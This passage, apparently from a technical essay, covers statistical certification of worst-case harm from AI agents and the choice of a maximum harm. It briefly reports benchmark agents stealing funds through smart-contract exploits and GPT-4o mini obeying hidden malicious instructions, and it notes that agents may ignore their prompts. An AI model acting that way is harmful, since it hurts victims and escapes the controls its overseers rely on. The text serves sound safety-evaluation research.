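g(c) and (1−c) × g(0) + c × g(1).

The lower limit applies when every score in the tail is c, as in system A, and the upper limit applies when the tail contains only zeros and ones, as in system B. In the example, the upper limit is roughly 1 million times c.

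If 1,000 runs all score zero, the lowest valid bound on the score's CVaR at level 0.95 is 0.06, so the bound on the harm CVaR is about 60,000. Reducing the harm bound to 1,000 requires a score bound of about 0.001, which takes about 60,000 runs that all score zero. A tester who measured harm directly, with a ceiling of 1 million, would need just as many runs, so putting harm on a 0–1 scale doesn't reduce the amount of testing required.

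This calculation requires a limit on the harm at a score of 1. If the top grade includes harms of any size, the score's CVaR gives no upper bound on the harm's CVaR. A quantile bound remains useful if it is below the top grade and each lower grade has a known limit. For example, if the 95th percentile is at most L3, at least 95% of runs cause no more harm than the worst action that counts as L3.

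Both conversions also require the score to rank outcomes by harm. A completion score doesn't do this, since it can rank a finished petty fraud above a half-finished attack. The profit ratio in CyberChainBench doesn't either, because taking all of a small sum scores higher than taking half of a large one. A toxicity score may not rank replies by harm across different settings. Chen and colleagues (2025) note that a sentence scoring 0.85 could be very toxic at work but acceptable in historical research.

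### Counting runs above a grade

The share of runs at or above a chosen grade also stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the grades in order. Li and colleagues use the share graded 3 or higher as their main measure, partly because it depends less on how each of their four AI judges uses the scale. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the run reached this threshold.

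Their results show how much the choice of values matters. GPT-5.5 did worse than Llama-4-Maverick on the main measure, reaching grade 3 in 21.2% of runs compared with 16.2%. But its average grade was lower, at 0.71 compared with 1.68. If we gave every grade below 3 a value close to 0 and every other grade a value close to 1, GPT-5.5 would also have the worse average, even though the order of the grades would be unchanged.

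Claude Opus 4.7 had no run at grade 3 or above in 80 attempts. Each scenario appeared in two versions, so Li and colleagues treated the 40 scenarios as the independent units and reported a 95% upper limit of 8.81% on the failure rate. Forty units are too few to give a useful CVaR certificate at level 0.95, because even with no failures, a bound below the top grade requires at least 59 independent runs.

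### Open-ended harm scores

A tester can avoid saturation by scoring harm in dollars or hours without a top grade. The bound on CVaR is then infinite unless the tester adds a ceiling or a tail assumption, and the estimate itself may depend on very few runs. In SCONE-bench, agents exploited 19 vulnerabilities that dated from after the models' training data ended, and two of them accounted for 92% of the stolen value. In CyberChainBench, one theft accounts for almost half of the $1.1 billion that the original attackers took.

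When a few runs determine the average, grading errors in those runs matter a great deal. Owiredu-Ashley compared three AI judges with a program that graded each run from the agent's recorded actions. The judges agreed closely overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. But all three gave L4 to every run that the program graded L6. Only three of the 188 runs they judged were in this group, so the errors had little effect on the overall agreement.

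The effect on estimated harm could be enormous. In one condition, GPT-4o mini faced hidden malicious instructions in 50 runs, and the worst five runs were two at L6, one at L5 and two at L4. Suppose again that each level is ten times as harmful as the one below, starting from 1 at L0:

| Average over the worst five runs | Program's grades | With both L6 runs graded L4 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 5.0 | 4.2 |
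| Harm | 424,000 | 28,000 |

The same mistake lowers the average level by 16% and the average harm by 93%. More test runs wouldn't correct it if the judges kept missing escalation. A certificate computed from their grades would cover only the losses they report, which could be far below the real ones.

### Why testers still use bounded scores

A bounded score limits how much a grading mistake can change the estimate. With 1,000 runs scored from 0 to 1, one wrong grade can change the estimated CVaR at level 0.95 by at most 0.02. Certifying a CVaR of at most 0.1 takes about 600 clean runs, which is feasible for many developers.

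Many harms also have no agreed price. A grade lets a developer compare toxic text, privacy breaches and deleted files without converting them into dollars. Xiao and colleagues chose smart contracts because the stolen funds have a market value. They note that pricing most other software flaws would require speculative estimates of the consequences.

Even where dollar values exist, a total can reflect the choice of test cases more than the agent's ability. Xiao and colleagues found that the value of an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held. On 200 cases from CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost equal average profit ratios, 0.44 and 0.43, but GPT-5.5 stole $57.4 million and GPT-5.4 stole $25.3 million. The ratio better measures how reliably each model exploits a typical flaw, while the total is closer to what the victims would lose.

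A developer who uses a bounded score should also report a bound on the share of runs that reach the top grade, because all harms in that grade get the same score.

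## Choosing a maximum harm when losses are heavy-tailed

Harm measured in dollars, hours or deaths has no highest value, as harm on a grading scale does, so someone has to choose a maximum. For several kinds of harm, the records suggest that extreme losses are far worse than common ones, so a multiple of the worst loss on record may not be high enough.

### Harms with an infinite fitted mean

Banks keep unusually good records of their operational losses, which come from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. In 2004, Moscadelli analysed 47,000 of these losses from 89 banks, fitting generalized Pareto curves to the largest losses in each of eight business lines. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) summarizes his results. In six lines the tail index was below 1, which implies an infinite mean,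 and in three of those it was significantly below 1 at the 95% level. The lowest index was 0.72. The other two lines had indices of about 1.02 and 1.18.

If the mean loss is infinite, so is CVaR, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that an infinite CVaR is hard to interpret as a capital reserve. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, described a "one loss causes ruin" problem with such models, in which a single loss can wipe out a bank's capital. Not everyone accepts the fitted models, and Embrechts, in *Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, contrasts Moscadelli's work with that of Dutta and Perry, who concluded in 2006 that extreme value theory fails on this kind of data.

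Wang's *Infinite-mean Pareto distributions* lists studies that found infinite-mean models for fires, earthquakes, nuclear accidents and cyber incidents, among others. Epidemics may belong on the list. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed more than 1,000 people. From the 25 that killed more than 200,000, they estimated a tail index of 0.62. *COVID-19* (2020) cites a separate estimate of the tail index, close to 1, for the distribution of early COVID-19 infections across US counties.

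Twenty-five epidemics are too few to estimate the index precisely. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values with a finite mean. The mean still appeared infinite when Cirillo and Taleb repeated the fit after changing every death toll at random by up to 20%, and again after removing up to seven epidemics. These checks address unreliable records but can't make up for the small number of large epidemics. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) found that a log-normal curve, which always has a finite mean, fits the same death tolls about as well as a power law.

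There appear to be no data on the severity of AI incidents good enough to fit a tail. Collections of incidents rely largely on press reports, which over-represent striking cases and rarely give losses in a common unit. The closest evidence comes from cryptocurrency thefts like those in CyberChainBench, where one theft made up almost half of the total. That looks like a heavy tail, but the cases cover only one kind of crime, and the benchmark's designers chose them.

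### Limits from physics, design and law

Some limits on harm are certain but far too high to be useful. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, and *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions* notes that no loss can exceed the total wealth in the world. Suppose a tester scores an AI system by the deaths it causes and takes the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion as B. After 1,000 runs without a death, the lowest valid upper bound on CVaR at level 0.95 is about 460 million deaths. Lowering that bound to one death would take about 460 billion deathless runs.

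Limits built into the system can be much lower. An agent that pays with a card limited to $5,000 per run can't spend more than that in a run. But the card limit doesn't cap the harm from the agent's purchases, the contracts it signs or the files it leaks. Each of these needs its own limit before the developer can add the limits to get a ceiling on total harm.

The control can also fail. Suppose it fails in one run in a million, and the loss then exceeds the limit by $10 million on average. By the formula for capped losses, these failures add 0.000001 × $10 million / 0.05 = $200 to CVaR at level 0.95. A tester would need about 3 million clean runs to certify a failure rate that low. A limit that the card issuer enforces is a better basis for a ceiling than an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the runs where the agent ignores its instructions may well do the most damage.

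A ceiling on each run also doesn't limit the total loss by much. If 10,000 copies of the agent share a flaw and each spends its full $5,000, the total loss is $50 million.

Legal and financial limits usually apply to whoever pays for the harm. In their 2016 paper, Cirillo and Taleb consider a bank worth $10 billion. Losing $10 billion would already ruin the bank, so they count any larger loss as $10 billion. They explicitly include only the bank's own losses, not those that spread through the financial system. If an AI company worth $10 billion causes $15 billion of harm, other people bear at least $5 billion of it.

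The same goes for insurance against AI harms, since a policy limit caps only what the insurer pays.

Thresholds in AI laws don't set a maximum harm either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. These are minimums, so an incident with 51 deaths and one with a million both qualify. The act also caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, but that limits what the developer pays the state, not how much harm an incident can do.

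### Cirillo and Taleb's method

A heavy-tailed loss with a very high maximum looks just like one with no maximum until an observed loss comes close to the maximum. Before that, an analyst who fits an ordinary power law will find an infinite mean, which is impossible for a loss with a maximum. Cirillo and Taleb call such losses "apparently" infinite-mean and estimate their mean in three steps.

They first stretch the scale so that the maximum B moves to infinity. If L is the lowest loss of interest, a loss of y becomes

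z = L + B × ln((B−L)/(B−y)).

The stretching hardly changes losses far below B. With B at 7.7 billion deaths, the Black Death's toll of 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. A toll of 3.85 billion, half the world's population, becomes about 5.3 billion. The stretched value grows without limit as the toll approaches B.

The second step is to fit a generalized Pareto curve to the stretched losses above a threshold. The curve is compatible with these losses because neither has an upper limit.

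Finally, they convert the fitted curve back to the original scale and compute its mean. If L is the threshold, the mean of the losses above it is

L + (1 − L/B) × ∫ P(Z > L + w) × e^(−w/B) dw, with w running from 0 to infinity,

where Z is a stretched loss that exceeds the threshold. Without the factor e^(−w/B), the integral would be infinite for a tail index of 1 or less. The factor is almost 1 for losses far below B and falls quickly towards zero for stretched losses well above B, which makes the integral finite. Cirillo and Taleb call the result the "shadow mean" because the sample doesn't show it.

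For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. The shadow mean seems too low for their own fit. They estimated a scale of about 1.17 million deaths for these epidemics but calculated the mean with a scale of about 0.21 million, which describes the tail for all 72 epidemics, including those below the threshold. The larger scale implies a median of 1.7 million deaths above the threshold, close to the actual 1.5 million, while the smaller one implies about 0.5 million. With the larger scale, the formula gives a mean of about 57 million.

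The mean depends on the assumed maximum, as the same calculation shows for other values of B:

| Assumed maximum | Mean deaths in epidemics above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| 770 million | 23 million |
| 3.85 billion | 43 million |
| 7.7 billion | 57 million |
| 77 billion | 139 million |
| None | Infinite |

Raising the maximum, B, tenfold multiplies the mean by about 2.5. In general, when the tail index a is below 1, the mean grows roughly as B^(1−a). A certificate issued after a clean record grows in proportion to B, because it must hold for every possible tail shape below B. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate grows more slowly because it assumes one particular shape.

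In this case, error in the fitted shape parameter affects the mean more than error in the maximum does. If we keep the scale fixed and move the shape parameter by one standard error either way, the mean ranges from about 14 million to 147 million. The maximum is the world's population, which is known too accurately for its error to change the mean that much.

Cirillo and Taleb used Moscadelli's fits for bank losses and set the maximum loss, B, at €100 billion. When they halved B, the 99th percentile of corporate finance losses stayed at about €9.7 million, but expected shortfall at the same level fell by 13%, from €191 million to €166 million. For asset management, whose tail index is above 1, expected shortfall fell by only 2%. They conclude that an error in B matters little unless it changes the order of magnitude. Bank analysts can usually estimate B that closely because they know roughly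 what the bank is worth, but a developer may not be able to if they are unsure whether an agent could reach one customer's database or every customer's.

Cirillo and Taleb also tested the method on 1,000 simulated losses between 100 and 100 million, with a tail index of 0.8. The true mean was 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, and the method's estimate was 5,922. That is impressively close, but they supplied the true maximum, and a maximum ten times too high would have raised the estimate by more than 50%. The result is also an estimate rather than a certificate, though it does show how much a tester could gain from knowing the shape of the tail.

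### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) examines how unknown tail risks affect cost-benefit analysis when nobody can name a convincing maximum harm.

Let C be future consumption as a share of today's. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to society, where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen by 99%. The average of C^(−η) over possible futures, adjusted for impatience, determines how much society should give up today to have slightly more later. This average is the counterpart of expected loss for an AI system.

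If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the average of C^(−η) is finite. In practice, people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. When Weitzman allowed for that uncertainty, the normal distribution became a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink only like a power. C^(−η) grows exponentially as the logarithm of C falls, which is faster than the tail shrinks, so the average is infinite however many observations there are.

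Weitzman made the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below some level D, which caps the value of an extra unit at D^(−η). He tied D to λ, a measure of how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. At η = 2, D is 1/(1+λ) of today's consumption. A λ of 100, in line with common estimates of the value of one person's life as a multiple of yearly consumption, puts D at about 1%. A λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%.

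The "dismal theorem" is that, for any fixed amount of data, the average grows without limit as λ does. An extra unit at today's consumption is worth 1. A one-in-10,000 chance of ending up at D adds about 1 to the average if λ is 100 and about 100 if λ is 1,000, so the choice of λ can decide the whole analysis. Weitzman admits that people are very unsure of the value of λ.

An AI tester faces the same difficulty, because no fixed number of clean runs can certify a low conditional value-at-risk if the assumed maximum harm is high enough. Weitzman's analysis is Bayesian, unlike Bahadur and Savage's, but both results depend on how little we can learn about very rare events from a finite sample.

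According to Weitzman, the only legitimate way to avoid this problem is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. We often have such knowledge when a risk affects only a small part of what a person or society owns. He thought climate change was different because it could affect everything at once. He named "runaway computer systems" among the half-dozen or so other risks that might be comparable.

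### Nordhaus's criticism and the replies

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

One of Nordhaus's objections is that, in the theory, an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. This implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the impact is, even at odds of one in 10 to the power of a million. He finds this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

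He also thinks scientists can put a limit on the uncertain quantity itself. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper limit of about 12 °C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. With such a limit, the result is finite.

His last argument uses ten-year falls in output per person, which he measured in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He fitted a power law to the large falls. By his calculation, the tail was thin enough that the average would be infinite only if society were implausibly averse to risk, with η of about 4 or more.

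Weitzman had already answered the 2009 version in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a catastrophe and that it is easy to remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or changing the value placed on ruin. But the finite result then depends heavily on how the analyst removes the infinity. He added that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models, so by objecting to its extreme results, Nordhaus was admitting that those models depended on it too.

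Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives an example of two distributions that are similar in the middle but very different in the tail. He modeled the warming from doubled carbon dioxide with a normal curve and a Pareto curve, both with a median of 3 °C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 °C. The chance of at least 10 °C is 1.4% on the Pareto curve and less than one in a million on the normal curve.

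A limit on temperature also doesn't tell us the maximum harm. Weitzman notes that a standard damage formula predicts that 10 °C of warming would reduce world output by only 19%. If that loss came in 200 years, it would be equivalent to the economy growing at 1.9% a year instead of 2%. He thinks the true harm could be far greater, since much of the world's population might live in places with periods of lethal heat. Similarly, a limit on what an agent can spend doesn't tell us the maximum harm it can do.

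Nordhaus is right that a defensible limit removes the infinity, and a spending cap that an outside party enforces can be more secure than any limit on the climate. His economic history is weaker evidence, because records since 1950 can't rule out a kind of collapse that hasn't happened yet, just as 1,000 clean runs can't rule out a rare ruinous loss. Weitzman is right that if a limit is chosen only to make the answer finite, that choice determines the answer. The reasons for a certificate's maximum harm, B, therefore deserve as much scrutiny as its test results.

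### A ceiling that is too high or too low

A ceiling that is too high gives a true but useless certificate, like the bound of 460 million deaths for a system that caused none in 1,000 runs.

A ceiling that is too low makes the certificate false. Suppose the tester assumes B = 1,000 hours, but the agent causes a loss of 100,000 hours in 0.2% of runs and no loss otherwise. The probability that none of the 1,000 test runs includes the large loss is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. In that case, the certificate gives an upper bound of 60 hours, while the true CVaR at level 0.95 is 0.002 × 100,000 / 0.05 = 4,000 hours.

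The other 86.5% of tests contain at least one loss of 100,000 hours, which shows that the ceiling was too low. The tester therefore issues a certificate only when the test contains no such loss, and every certificate issued is false. With the correct ceiling of 100,000 hours, the same results would have given a true bound of about 6,000 hours.

A rarer loss makes the certificate less wrong but more likely to be wrong. If the large loss occurs in 0.01% of runs, the true CVaR is 200 hours, and the certificate of 60 hours is false in 90% of tests. The worst case is a loss just frequent enough to push CVaR above the certificate. If the true maximum is M, such a loss stays out of the test with a probability of about δ^(B/M), which at δ = 0.05 gives:

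| True maximum | How often the certificate can be false |
|---|---|
| Equal to the assumed B | 5% |
| 2 times B | 22% |
| 10 times B | 74% |
| 100 times B | 97% |

Even a ceiling half as high as it should be can more than quadruple the failure rate. More runs won't help, because the probabilities in the table don't depend on n. More runs lower the certificate, so even rarer losses are enough to make it false.

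### Reporting the bound for every ceiling

The tester can avoid staking the certificate on one value of B by publishing the bound as a function of it. For the coding agent whose largest loss in 1,000 runs was 10 hours, the simple certificate is

CVaR at level 0.95 ≤ 9.4 + 0.06 × B hours.

| If no run can lose more than | CVaR is at most about |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 15 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 69 hours |
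| 10,000 hours | 610 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
| 1 million hours | 60,000 hours |

With 95% confidence, all the rows are correct simultaneously, because they follow from the same result, that at most 0.3% of runs lose more than the largest loss in the test. So a reader can pick a row after seeing the results without weakening the guarantee, as long as the reasons for that row's ceiling come from outside the test.

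The formula can also be solved for the ceiling. A developer who wants to claim a CVaR of at most 100 hours needs a ceiling of about 1,500 hours. Whoever approves the agent can then ask whether a run could cause a larger loss, which is easier to discuss than a tail average. If a few runs could, the reader can replace the ceiling in the formula with the average loss among runs worse than any in the test, but that figure needs justifying too.

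The developer should first propose a value for B and justify it, because it knows what the agent can reach and which controls limit it. The justification should state whose losses count, what each control prevents and what happens if the control fails. But the developer also gains from a low B, since halving B almost halves the bound when few losses occur. A reviewer with no stake in approval should therefore check the justification before the test, with help from people who know the systems at risk. For example, a hospital's engineers can judge better than a statistician how much harm a corrupted patient database would cause.

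An insurer can justify the limit on its own payments, but it shouldn't set the ceiling on harm to everyone else. A regulator should set that ceiling, or another body that represents the people who would bear the remaining losses.

The argument that no loss can exceed B needs review whenever the agent gains a new permission, even if the agent hasn't changed. A single loss above B, in testing or in use, shows that the bound was wrong and invalidates every certificate that relied on it.
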